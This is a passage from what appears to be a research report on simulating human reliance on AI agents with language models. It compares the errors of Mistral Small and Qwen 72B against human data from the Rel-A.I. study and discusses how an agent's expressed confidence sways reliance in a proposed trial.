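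| Source of the estimate | Average error in reliance rates | Average error in differences between subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 22.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Qwen 72B | 30.9 points | 19.6 points |
| Assuming no differences between subjects | not applicable | 4.6 points |
| Repeating the study with new people (expected) | not applicable | 3.5 points |

Wang and Hu tested four models by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the choices. Mistral Small was the most accurate of the four, but its estimates of how reliance varied by subject were worse than assuming no variation. This is a serious weakness for testing maps, which are supposed to make reliance vary by type of task. Qwen 72B ranked the 15 rates in nearly the same order as people did, so a researcher who looked only at the ranking might have trusted it.

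The comparison is limited because Wang and Hu used open models with up to 72 billion parameters, far behind today's best, and had only the averages from the human study. Stronger models may imitate users better, but researchers would have to show this by comparing them with real people. The proposed trial would test this well if researchers recorded the simulated users' choices before the first person took part. Until then, simulated users can help researchers find confusing instructions and software faults.

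In Rel-A.I., people relied on the agent 83% to 90% of the time when it sounded very sure and 6% to 15% when it sounded unsure. At any one level of confidence, the subject matter changed reliance by only 7 to 10 points. If an agent in the trial sounded more confident in one group than in another, its tone could easily outweigh the effect of a map. This is another reason to show every group the same recorded results.
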